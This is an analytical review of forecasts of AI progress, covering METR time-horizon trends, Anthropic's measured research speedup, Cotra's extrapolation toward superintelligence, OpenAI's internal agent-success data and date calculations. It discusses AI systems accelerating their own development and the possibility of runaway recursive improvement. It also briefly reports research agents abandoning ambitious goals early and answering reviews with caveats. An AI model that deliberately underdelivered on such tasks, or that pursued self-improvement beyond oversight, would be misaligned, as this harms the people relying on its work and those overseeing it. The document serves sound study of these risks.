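To turn this into a forecast, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's projection of its compute spending up to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that the amount of compute a dollar buys would keep growing at its past rate. In the resulting scenario, OpenAI's compute grows at about its historical rate until around 2028, then more slowly.

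| Milestone | Delay compared with simple extrapolation |
|---|---|
| One-week time horizon at 50% reliability | 2 years |
| One-month time horizon at 50% reliability | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One-month time horizon at 80% reliability | 7 years |

A slowdown delays harder milestones more because more of the doublings they need come after it begins. Suppose the doubling time lengthens from seven months to 21. Each remaining doubling then takes 14 months longer, so a milestone three doublings away arrives three and a half years late, and one six doublings away arrives seven years late. The 80% time horizon is always shorter than the 50% one, so it needs more doublings to reach the same length and is delayed more.

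Adding human researchers to the equation for algorithms has little effect. If OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6x a year, halving compute growth would cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. But assuming that γ falls as compute rises, which the flattening in the data weakly suggests, increases the delay in reaching a one-week time horizon from two years to seven.

Whitfill and colleagues call the scenario mainly illustrative and published a calculator that accepts any compute path. A forecaster would want a newer path, since the money available for compute has grown quickly. Todd puts the combined revenue growth of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, at 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025 and an annualised 8x in early 2026. Most of the increase comes from Anthropic, which had been growing about 10x a year, while OpenAI grew 3–4x. An industry-wide slowdown in 2028 is therefore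 less certain than it looked from OpenAI's projection. Still, revenue doesn't guarantee compute, because data centers take time to build. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI, whom Whitfill and colleagues cite, expect increasing lead times to slow compute growth.

Because time horizons have grown faster since 2024, a slowdown would also delay fewer milestones. If the 50% time horizon doubles every 3.6 months from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, it reaches one month of work in spring 2027, before OpenAI's projected slowdown begins. The slowdown would then no longer delay this milestone by four years, but it would still delay later ones.

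Whitfill and colleagues derived a constant γ from the premise that time horizons grew at a constant rate from 2019 to 2025. If that growth sped up around 2024 without a matching increase in compute growth, the derivation fails and the model leaves out something important.

The main model deliberately leaves out AI that does research. Its only input to better algorithms is experimental compute, so adding human or AI researchers makes no difference. The model therefore rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own algorithms faster and faster without needing more compute. The forecasts are meant to apply only until such a process begins, if it ever does.

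### Anthropic's index and its slope ratio

Anthropic has published the most evidence on whether AI assistance is already speeding up progress. In April 2026 it began reporting its own index, the AECI. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant who has worked with METR and Epoch AI, the AECI uses Epoch AI's method but adds Anthropic's internal benchmarks. Anthropic published the results only as a chart, so the consultant had to read the values off it.

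Anthropic summarises the trend with a slope ratio, the growth rate after a chosen date divided by the growth rate before it. A ratio of 2 means the index is rising twice as fast. Soon after the chosen date, a single model can determine the ratio. If an index has been rising 12 points a year and the first model after that date, two months later, gains six points instead of two, the new growth rate is 36 points a year and the slope ratio is 3. If the next model is back on the old trend line, the ratio returns to 1.

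In spring 2026, Claude Mythos Preview also scored well above Anthropic's earlier trend. The LessWrong post *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* converted the model's gain since Opus 4.6 into 2.86 doublings of the 50% time horizon, which would raise the horizon from about 12 hours to 87. The upper end of METR's confidence interval for an early version was 55 hours, so the conversion probably overstated the gain.

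Claude Opus 4.7 then returned to the trend from before Mythos Preview, according to an Anthropic statement quoted by a commenter on the same post. The commenter suggests that Mythos Preview was a larger kind of model, so its high score reflected a one-time increase in size rather than faster research. On that view, Opus 4.7 is the fairer comparison, and it showed no speedup. But the commenter also considers it possible that Anthropic trained Opus 4.7 partly on Mythos Preview's output. If so, Opus 4.7 may have stayed on trend only with the larger model's help.

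The ratio rose with later models. Zvi notes that Anthropic estimated a speedup of 1.5x or more in its September documentation for Opus 5.5. The estimate for Haiku 5.5 was 1.7x. A ratio that stays high over several models is much better evidence than a ratio from one model, since a forecaster who relied on either of the spring models alone would have been badly wrong about the other.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

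From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's research from the inside to find out whether capability was growing faster, how much of any speedup came from AI, and whether bottlenecks would stop it. They published the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

Anthropic gave the outside researchers benchmark scores for unreleased models, compute figures for different parts of training, headcounts, internal surveys and records of how efficient its algorithms had become. They also interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and met frequently with two of the company's own researchers who work on measuring the speedup. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

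METR's main published measurement is the AECI slope ratio. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that pace the company made about two years' worth of its earlier progress in one year. The ratio is higher than the 1.7x for Haiku 5.5 because METR included newer, unreleased models, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains. Three of these, which METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*

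The confidence interval doesn't cover every choice in the analysis. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that it falls to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models.

METR combined this with its other evidence and judged that Anthropic is now improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. It wouldn't be surprised if the true ratio were 1.3 or 3. This judgment applies to well-specified tasks, and METR is even less sure about broader work. METR reports considerable disagreement among the staff involved, although most accept the doubling.

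The result surprised people who follow the subject closely. METR had expected diminishing returns to make such a speedup difficult without a remarkable increase in some other input. According to Zvi, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x in 2026.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that training compute didn't start growing faster, which rules out the simplest explanation for the speedup. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speedup to Anthropic's use of AI. If the pace has doubled, the other causes alone would have raised it to 1.2 times its earlier rate. METR thinks those causes played a larger role in late 2025, so the 80% estimate applies to October 2026 rather than the whole year.

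If that is right, it is a problem for forecasts like Whitfill and colleagues' main model, in which time horizons grow twice as fast only if compute does. The model could still describe the years before AI contributed much, and a compute slowdown would still slow progress. But the ratio of time-horizon growth to compute growth that they estimated from 2018 to 2025 would be too low for Anthropic today.

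Anthropic's staff report even larger effects. The Indian Express reports that those who used the most capable internal model estimated in informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR treats these answers as very weak evidence because people gave them with little thought and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company as much. Staff also told METR that AI mostly speeds up research as an assistant. So far it does little research entirely on its own, though METR saw signs that this would change soon.

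Outsiders can't check the attribution of the speedup to AI, because Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR says the public must therefore rely on METR's judgment more than is ideal. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He argued that the details of what drives the speedup are commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI helps, and he promised a report with Anthropic's own analysis.

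A forecaster should therefore trust METR's slope ratio more than its 80% figure. The ratio is calculated from scores and dates, and it has a stated interval and published alternatives. The 80% figure is a judgment about evidence that, according to METR, even people who have seen all of it could plausibly interpret in several ways.

METR also published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) the same day. METR agreed with Anthropic that its models posed a low risk of catastrophe in mid-July, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR also concluded that Anthropic's public risk report from August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

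METR may still be overestimating the speedup. The AECI consists of tasks that are easy to check, and progress on these could be faster than progress in general. Causes other than AI may matter more than METR thinks. Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio even if recent progress were ordinary. For example, an index that rose 10 points a year before the break and 19 after it has a slope ratio of 1.9. If the normal pace was 13 points a year, the ratio relative to that pace would be about 1.5.

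Other evidence suggests METR could be too cautious. Some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and an average over the whole year would not show this. Further automation could add to the speedup. METR also found that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact.

### Cotra's extrapolation

Cotra, who didn't work on the assessment or see the redacted evidence, considers it the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She argues that if AI has doubled Anthropic's overall pace, it must have sped up its researchers by far more.

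Effective compute grows through both more training compute and better software. If AI speeds up only software progress, that progress has to more than double in speed for the overall growth rate to double. Cotra estimates that it would have to be 2.5 to 3 times as fast. These figures match software shares of two thirds and one half of the growth, respectively, since 1/3 + 2.5 × 2/3 = 2 and 1/2 + 3 × 1/2 = 2. She widens the range to 2–3x because the size of the speedup and AI's share of it are uncertain.

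Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Cotra assumes that labor and experimental compute matter equally, in the sense that

speed of software progress ∝ √(labor × experimental compute)

If the speed of software progress grows with the square root of labor (a weight of 0.5) and experimental compute is unchanged, making progress two to three times as fast takes four to nine times the labor. This range depends heavily on the weight. With a weight of 0.67, the OpenAI estimate that Whitfill and colleagues use, the same speedup takes only about three to five times the labor.

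Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. AI has to provide more and more labor to keep progress at double speed, and Anthropic has already had several months of faster progress. Cotra therefore raises her estimate to about 10x, but stresses that the true number could be much higher or lower. Her estimate is close to the 12x that staff report in polls, but METR has doubts about those polls, so the agreement adds little support.

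Cotra compares a tenfold increase in labor to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes in the outside world. This is different from giving each researcher ten assistants, because a team of ten rarely gets ten times as much done.

She then supposes that the speedup compounds, because better AI helps researchers build still better AI faster. Naive extrapolation then leads to superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human, within a year.

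One doubling of Anthropic's pace of progress is compatible with later doublings that come faster, at a steady rate or more slowly, depending on the returns to further progress. As a simplified example, suppose the pace doubles again whenever Anthropic completes as much progress as it used to make in two years. At today's doubled pace, that takes 12 months. The next doubling takes six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings would fit into two years. If each doubling instead takes twice as much progress as the one before, every doubling takes 12 months. If each takes three times as much, the doublings take 12, 18 and 27 months, and the speedup fades.

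Cotra also concludes that Anthropic has crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's framework for managing catastrophic risk. Anthropic had said only that it might soon meet it. The threshold is progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. METR's doubling is measured against the rate from March 2024 to October 2025, so if Anthropic sustained a faster rate before then, the threshold would be higher than METR's comparison suggests.

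### Other inputs and catching up

Cotra's tenfold estimate is too high if inputs other than AI labor grew faster than before. Anthropic's revenue has been growing about 10x a year, which can pay for more staff, data and experiments. METR's published finding about compute is on training compute, so it doesn't by itself show that experimental compute stayed on trend.

If Anthropic had three times as much experimental compute as its old trend implied, making software progress three times as fast would take three times the labor instead of nine. AI would still be helping, but much less than Cotra calculates. METR's 80% estimate is evidence against this explanation, since METR saw data on Anthropic's inputs. But that estimate is uncertain, and the evidence for it is mostly redacted.

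Anthropic may also have been catching up. A company that is behind can adopt methods its competitors have already proved, so it can improve faster than the frontier even if the frontier's pace stays the same. The speedup falls from 1.9x to 1.4x when METR includes other companies' models, which is consistent with catching up explaining part of it. Epoch AI's public data also shows a smaller speedup for the industry, whose record scores have risen about 1.3 times as fast since GPT-5 as they did among reasoning models up to December 2025.

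Those records exclude unreleased models, and METR's ratio rose when it added them. Catching up also can't explain gains that Anthropic makes after reaching the frontier. Even so, a slope ratio for one company is a poor base rate for AI as a whole. Applying Anthropic's 1.9x to METR's 3.6-month doubling time, which gives 1.9 months, would count some of the same speedup twice, because recent models already influence the 3.6 months.

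### Whether the speedup can sustain itself

AI assistance can speed up progress without making it accelerate forever. The version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labor gives a rough way to distinguish the two cases. With a λ/β of 0.95 and a labor weight of 0.67, each doubling of research labor eventually produces about 0.64 doublings of algorithmic quality (0.95 × 0.67).

Suppose each doubling of effective compute makes AI good enough to add m doublings of research labor. One doubling of effective compute then leads to a further 0.64 × m doublings through better algorithms, which lead to (0.64 × m)² more, and so on. If 0.64 × m is less than 1, the series has a finite sum:

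eventual pace / old pace = 1 / (1 − 0.64 × m)

If it is 1 or more, the sum is infinite and progress keeps accelerating.

| Increase in research labor per doubling of effective compute | Eventual pace, if compute and hiring keep growing as before |
|---|---|
| None | 1x |
| 1.4x | 1.5x |
| 1.7x | 2x |
| 2x | 2.8x |
| 2.4x | 5.2x |
| 3x or more | No limit |

Feedback half as strong as a runaway process requires is enough for a lasting doubling of the pace. So even if AI caused all of Anthropic's speedup, that wouldn't show that the speedup will compound into superintelligence.

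Cotra's tenfold figure can be used to estimate very roughly where Anthropic is in this table. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithms have improved about 3.5x a year, and they cite an estimate that training compute has grown 4–5x a year. Together, these imply that effective compute has grown about 16x a year, or four doublings. If Anthropic's effective compute grew at twice that pace, it would have doubled eight times since October 2025. If AI also multiplied research labor by ten over that period, which is 3.3 doublings, then m is about 0.4, and each doubling of effective compute would have raised labor by a third.

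With feedback that weak, the pace would eventually settle at about 1.4 times the old rate. It can be higher for a while, because a sudden increase in labor brings a burst of discoveries before ideas get harder to find, but it then falls back unless labor keeps growing fast enough.

These inputs are all imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for algorithmic progress, for example, runs from 1.9x to 37x a year. But even at 1.9x, m would rise only to about 0.5, and the feedback would still be too weak to sustain acceleration. With m at 0.4, λ/β would have to be almost four times the OpenAI estimate for progress to keep accelerating.

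The greater uncertainty is whether m will stay at its current value. People who use AI research assistants still choose the experiments and interpret the results themselves, which limits how much labor better AI can add. If AI systems begin to do whole projects on their own, each improvement could add much more. METR saw early signs of such autonomy and found no significant bottlenecks in algorithms, data or compute that would stop further progress in the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that finding because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment.

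Future AECI scores could help distinguish these possibilities, provided Anthropic also publishes better measurements of how much AI adds to research labor. Suppose that contribution levels off. If the slope ratio then falls towards 1.4, diminishing returns are about as strong as the OpenAI estimate implies. If the ratio stays near 2 for another year or two, the returns to research are higher than that estimate, and a smaller improvement in AI assistance could start a runaway process.

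## Whether benchmark growth rates hold for real research work

AI agents may have a shorter time horizon today on real research than on METR's tasks, or their time horizon on real research may take longer to double. These two possibilities lead to very different forecasts.

Suppose the time horizon on a benchmark is k times the one on real work, and both double every d months. AI then reaches any given time horizon on real work later than on the benchmark, by

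delay = d × log2(k)

This delay is the same for near and distant milestones. But if real work has a longer doubling time, the delay grows with every doubling. The table shows the delay in each case when the benchmark time horizon doubles every four months.

| Doublings needed on the benchmark | Real horizon 32 times shorter, same growth | Same level, real horizon doubles every eight months | Both |
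|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 months | 12 months | 52 months |
| 6 | 20 months | 24 months | 64 months |
| 9 | 20 months | 36 months | 76 months |

A forecaster can correct for lower performance on real work than on benchmarks after measuring real work once, but detecting slower growth takes several measurements, made in the same way over a long enough period.

### OpenAI's records of its own research

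OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) tracks how often coding agents succeed at the tasks the company's researchers give them. An AI classifier judged each outcome, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. It grouped the rest by the estimated time a person would need, whereas METR timed people on many of its tasks. The chart omits any point based on fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users.

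Success generally rose between January and July, but over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours.

A November update, also called *Research acceleration*, extends the data to October. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

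METR's logistic formula turns these percentages into a rough growth rate. The geometric midpoints of the two groups are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, one doubling apart. Across that doubling in length, the log-odds of success fell by 0.69 in March and 0.46 in October. Extending each line to 50% success gives a time horizon of 51 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled 1.4 times in seven months, a doubling time of five months.

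By this estimate, OpenAI's agents have a much shorter time horizon on real research than on METR's tasks, but that horizon is growing at a similar pace. However, the growth estimate is sensitive to small changes in the success rates. The doubling time would be about seven months if both October success rates were five percentage points lower, and 3.8 months if both were five points higher. OpenAI's data therefore can't show which of METR's growth rates is right for real work.

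### How the choice of tasks affects the trend

METR gives every model in a suite largely the same tasks, while OpenAI's data depend on which tasks researchers choose to delegate. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in what researchers delegate may explain part of the improvement. The effect could be large because success varies so much by kind of work. The table combines OpenAI's figures with two from the same update reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*.

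| Kind of work | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models | 25% |

Success rates also differ between broader categories. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

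Suppose researchers delegate only monitoring and code for running finished models, and the agents don't improve at either. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of the delegated tasks, the overall success rate still rises from 36% to 57%. Something like this may have happened at OpenAI, which reported in September that agent use had grown notably for technical help and monitoring, the two kinds of work in the table with the highest success rates.

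But OpenAI also found that researchers were delegating longer and more high-level tasks, which would lower overall success. Comparing tasks of the same estimated length corrects for the longer tasks, but not for harder tasks of the same length. The bias could therefore go in either direction. OpenAI could remove the bias by running each new model on the same fixed set of past requests.

### Naam's estimate of the gap

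In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam argues that benchmarks exaggerate both the level and the growth rate. He uses OpenAI's data and a similar chart that Google DeepMind published with its Gemini Argon model. Google's chart covers a single period, so it can show a level but not a growth rate. Naam says Anthropic hasn't published comparable data.

One analyst estimates that the time horizon on real research, at 80% success, is about 16 minutes for OpenAI's models and nine for Google's. Using the rule that time horizons double with every five ECI points, he estimates horizons on METR's scale that are 33 times as long as the real-research horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long at Google. The original *AI 2027* scenario, a 2025 forecast of very rapid AI progress, was too high by a factor of more than 100.

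Multiplying 16 minutes by 33 gives about nine hours, and multiplying nine minutes by 41 gives about six hours. Both exceed every 80% time horizon on the METR chart Naam shows, which ends at about four hours with Claude Mythos Preview, so some of the gap may come from extrapolating the ECI rule too far. Four hours is 15 times as long as OpenAI's 16 minutes, although OpenAI's researchers were using newer models by October.

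Familiarity with the work probably explains much of the remaining gap. METR's human times are for people new to a project, and Naam accepts that an expert might be up to ten times as fast. If OpenAI's estimates assume someone who already knows the project, a tenfold difference would shrink the gap from 33x to about 3x.

METR's tasks are also tidier than real work. According to METR's own list of differences, which Witkin quotes, the tasks involve no other agents, rarely require careful use of a limited resource and rarely punish mistakes. METR has found that AI agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their results drop substantially when the scoring covers the work as a whole rather than only what a program can check.

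Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. Such an allowance has a large effect at 80% success. If 15% of requests were impossible, Claude Opus 4.5 would have to succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. Based on its success curve, its 80% time horizon would fall from 27 minutes to 2.5, while its 50% time horizon would fall only from 289 minutes to 157. Naam is right to make an adjustment, but the 16-minute figure depends heavily on the size of that adjustment, though he says his overall conclusions don't.

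Even the full 33x gap is only about five doublings, and Naam points out that exponential growth covers a hundredfold gap in seven. If AI improves at real work as fast as it does on METR's benchmark, the gap delays each milestone by 18 months at a 3.6-month doubling time, or by almost three years at a seven-month doubling time. Naam's argument for a much longer delay therefore depends on AI improving more slowly at real work than on the benchmark.

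### Slow growth at 80% success

Naam finds that OpenAI's 80% time horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. This seems to conflict with the large gains on longer tasks, but both can be true. The two lines that give OpenAI's 50% time horizons can also be extended to 80%:

| Success level | March | October | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 5 months |
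| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The 80% values are rough, because the lines come from tasks of two hours or more. They match Naam's 16 minutes partly by luck, since his figure includes an adjustment and theirs doesn't. But they show how the same data can give a fast growth rate at one success level and a slow one at another. In METR's formula,

log2(time horizon) = (a − log-odds of the chosen success level) / b

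If only a rises, time horizons at all success levels grow at the same rate. In OpenAI's data, b also fell, from 0.69 to 0.46, because the agents' odds of success improved more on the longer tasks. As b falls, the 50% and 80% time horizons move further apart.

Something similar happened in METR's own series in 2025. GPT-5 had a time horizon of two hours and 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, according to METR figures quoted in *tdko's Shortform* (2025). The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* noted that Opus 4.5's 27 minutes at 80% was about the same as for older models. In less than four months, the 50% time horizon had doubled while the 80% time horizon had risen by 8%.

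A forecaster who projected that 8% forward would have expected the 80% time horizon to double in about 2.7 years. A few months later, METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview was about four hours, nine times its estimate for Opus 4.5. New tasks and a corrected curve may account for part of the jump. Still, the flat stretch in 2025 was a poor predictor of later growth, and the flat stretch at OpenAI could be too.

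June to October is also a very short period. At a doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon should grow about 2.2x in four months, so Naam's argument depends on roughly one doubling not appearing. With the October value of b, one doubling would raise success from 80% to 86% on tasks of a given length. A modest change in the tasks that researchers delegate could hide that improvement.

OpenAI also updated its method between the two reports, and its treatment of human help may have changed. The September report counts some tasks in which people intervened as successes, while the November report describes agents completing tasks on their own. If stricter scoring turned an 80% success rate into 75%, the 80% time horizon would shrink by about a third even if the agents stayed the same. An analyst should therefore take both the first and the last month from the November report, as the comparison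 of March with October does.

New security restrictions at OpenAI may also have affected the results. On 7 August, after preliminary evidence that its Astra model might have critical cyber capabilities, the company began requiring researchers to run it in higher-security environments. If this led some of them to use weaker agents for everyday work, measured success would have grown more slowly than the capability of the best models.

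Naam's evidence that time horizons are shorter on real work than on benchmarks is therefore much stronger than his evidence that they are growing more slowly. A reasonable forecast would start from the shorter horizon and treat slower growth as one possibility until OpenAI has published a longer series with a stable method.

### Tasks that need judgment

OpenAI's data record agents' successes and failures only on work that researchers give them. In the September report, high-level planning was a minimal share of what agents produced, so the data leave out most decisions about what to research.

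Kinniment and colleagues gave models judgment tasks in METR's November update. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR concludes that some capabilities are still improving exponentially despite this weakness in judgment. Faisal (2026), citing *The Information*, reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

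A single round of results can't show how fast judgment is improving. If no model designs a useful evaluation, they all have a success rate of zero, even if some came much closer than others. That zero is also imprecise, because a model that fails 20 independent attempts in a row could still have a true success rate of up to 14%, at the 95% confidence level. The philosophy task is more promising for measuring a trend, because METR could track how far successive models are from human performance.

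*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a more direct test of research judgment. A team including Peter Kirgis at Princeton gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers, with six days, computing power and thousands of dollars in credits to answer them. The original papers' authors then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but quickly dropped them because of results from low-quality or synthetic data. They gave up their most ambitious goals within a day and finished with more than half of their credits unspent. They mostly responded to problems raised in automated reviews by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. This is a small test, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. But task length alone doesn't explain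 the failures, since the agents stopped with time and money left.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees. The six included the two models with the highest scores on the ECI, a broad benchmark index, so a top score on the index doesn't guarantee acceptable work.

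Agents' judgment also shows early signs of improving. OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with all the central ideas for GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Infobae reports that one researcher said his main idea had worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with every idea they named for both models. These anecdotes don't measure a trend, but they suggest that agents' weakness in judgment isn't permanent.

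### The objection to 50% success

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus objects that METR's best-known chart counts a model as capable of tasks it fails half the time. He calls the 50% level arbitrary and considers reliability the main problem with generative AI. Mythos Preview had almost exhausted METR's tasks at 50%, but there was plenty of room for improvement at 80%, and more at 95%. He argues that without data at 95% or 99%, nobody knows whether the trend continues at those levels.

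METR explains that measuring a 99% time horizon would require many more tasks, and very short ones, for which human times are harder to measure. Extending the Opus 4.5 curve to 99%, for example, gives a time horizon of about seven seconds, far shorter than most tasks anyone would delegate.

To show with 95% confidence that it succeeds at least 99% of the time, a model would also have to pass about 300 independent tasks of similar length without a failure. METR's TH1.1 suite has only 228 tasks of all lengths. If scoring errors made even 1% of the tasks impossible, a perfect model would only just reach 99%.

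METR expects time horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends over the long run. Marcus agrees that the 80% chart has the same general shape. But the similarity depends on b staying about the same, and OpenAI's data suggest that b can fall for months at a time. The growth rate at 99% is therefore unknown, and forecasters who need that reliability shouldn't assume the rate is the same as at 50%.

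How much reliability matters depends on how hard it is to find and fix mistakes. Suppose an agent completes 46% of tasks that would take a researcher three hours. Delegating one saves an average of 83 minutes, or about an hour if checking the result takes 20 minutes. In an OpenAI poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having the help of a mid-career engineer and a 2024 model. But an agent with a 46% success rate would be useless for work in which nobody checks the result and one mistake does serious damage. A forecast of when AI will speed up research can therefore use a lower success threshold than a forecast of when it will do research unsupervised.

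## Turning a growth rate into a date

To turn a doubling time into a date, a forecaster also needs a starting model and a target, meaning the length of task that AI has to reach. If the doubling time stays constant, the calculation takes one line:

date = start date + doubling time × log2(target horizon / current horizon)

The start date is the release date of the model that supplies the current horizon, and the logarithm is the number of doublings still to come.

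OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. This example assumes that its 50% time horizon is 40 hours, or one working week, which is the top of Todd's range for the strongest available models in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. The horizon would have to double 5.6 times to reach a working year of 2,000 hours, but only 2.1 times to reach METR's working month of 167 hours.

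The table gives the resulting dates for three doubling times. The first is the one Kinniment and colleagues reported in November, the second follows from growth in the ECI, and the third is METR's original estimate.

| Target horizon | Doublings | 3.6 months | 4.3 months | 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month (167 hours) | 2.1 | April 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| One year (2,000 hours) | 5.6 | May 2028 | September 2028 | December 2029 |
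| Three years (6,000 hours) | 7.2 | November 2028 | April 2029 | November 2030 |

The choice of doubling time matters more for distant targets. Forecasts that assume doubling times of 3.6 and seven months differ by 3.4 months for every doubling, which puts their dates seven months apart for month-long tasks, 19 months apart for year-long tasks and about two years apart for three-year tasks. Someone who only wants to know when AI will handle month-long tasks can mostly ignore the disagreement about the rate.

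Even at the slow rate of one doubling every seven months, extrapolating from GPT-6 Astra gives a surprisingly early date for a one-month horizon, November 2027. In its note on the limits of time horizons, METR used the long-run trend to project a one-month horizon in 2030. The difference comes mostly from the starting point. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 50 minutes in February 2025, and doubling that every seven months gives about five hours by September 2026, an eighth of the 40 hours assumed here for GPT-6 Astra. Starting from the newest model therefore adds about three doublings to the forecast, even at the old rate.

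The starting value is uncertain. METR says that its error bars have historically been a factor of about two in each direction, and wider for recent models. An error of a factor of two moves every date in the table by one doubling time. Taking the starting value from the fitted trend line at the newest model's date reduces the risk of relying on one lucky result.

A discount for real work has a larger effect. If AI's time horizon on real work is a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks, reaching the same horizon on real work takes another 3.3 doublings. That adds 12 months at the fast rate and 23 at the slow one, so AI would reach a one-year horizon on real work in May 2029 or November 2031. These dates assume that both horizons double equally fast, and OpenAI's records of its own research aren't enough to confirm that or rule it out.

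### When the doubling time changes

Suppose that growth is superexponential. Let D be the length of the next doubling, and let every later one take 10% less time than the one before it. The time needed for N doublings is then

time = D × (1 − 0.9^N) / 0.1

As N grows, 0.9^N shrinks towards zero and the total approaches 10D, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten times the length of the first. With D at 3.6 months, AI would pass every finite time horizon by September 2029.

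In the matching slowdown, each doubling takes 10% more time than the last:

time = D × (1.1^N − 1) / 0.1

This total has no upper limit, so the horizon can still reach any length, but it grows more slowly than an exponential. Eventually it rises in proportion to about the seventh power of the elapsed time.

Starting again from 40 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months, the three curves give these dates:

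| Target horizon | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month | April 2027 | April 2027 | April 2027 |
| One year | January 2028 | May 2028 | October 2028 |
| Three years | April 2028 | November 2028 | August 2029 |
| Unlimited | September 2029 | Never | Never |

All three curves reach a one-month horizon within the same month, so new measurements up to that point will hardly help distinguish them. Their dates for reaching the three-year target span 16 months.

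The result also depends on the size of the reduction. If each doubling takes 20% less time than the last, AI reaches a one-year horizon in September 2027 and an unlimited one in March 2028. With a 5% reduction, it reaches an unlimited horizon in September 2032. Past data can't establish which figure is right. METR's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6. A 10% reduction per doubling would produce about that fall over six doublings, but a single switch in 2024 from one constant rate to a faster one could also produce it.

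If an AGI would have an infinite time horizon, growth must be faster than exponential at some point before AGI arrives. But this argument, which METR accepts, doesn't establish when the upward bend begins. Growth could stay exponential until the horizon reaches several years and then bend sharply, or it could have begun to bend in 2024.

### Choosing a target

The formula needs a target in hours, but the milestones people care about aren't defined in hours. For instance, nobody knows what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers.

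METR warns that horizons of months or years are hard even to define. All its tasks are self-contained, whereas most months-long work involves other people. A three-year horizon could mean that an AI can replace a person on a three-year project, given the same feedback from a manager that the person would get, or that it can do the whole project without any feedback. When METR wrote this, none of its tasks involved a multi-turn conversation with a human, so it could not say which meaning was right.

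A longer horizon also doesn't translate directly into less work for people. METR points out that an AI that needs half as many interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, and each failure will take longer to fix. To work out how much an AI speeds up research, METR would also need to know how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand, which time horizons don't measure.

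For similar reasons, *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* objects to the common reading of METR's 2025 study as a forecast of AGI within five years. A projected horizon of one month refers to software tasks that take a month. The essay argues that the study provides little evidence about AGI, apart from some against the most aggressive forecasts.

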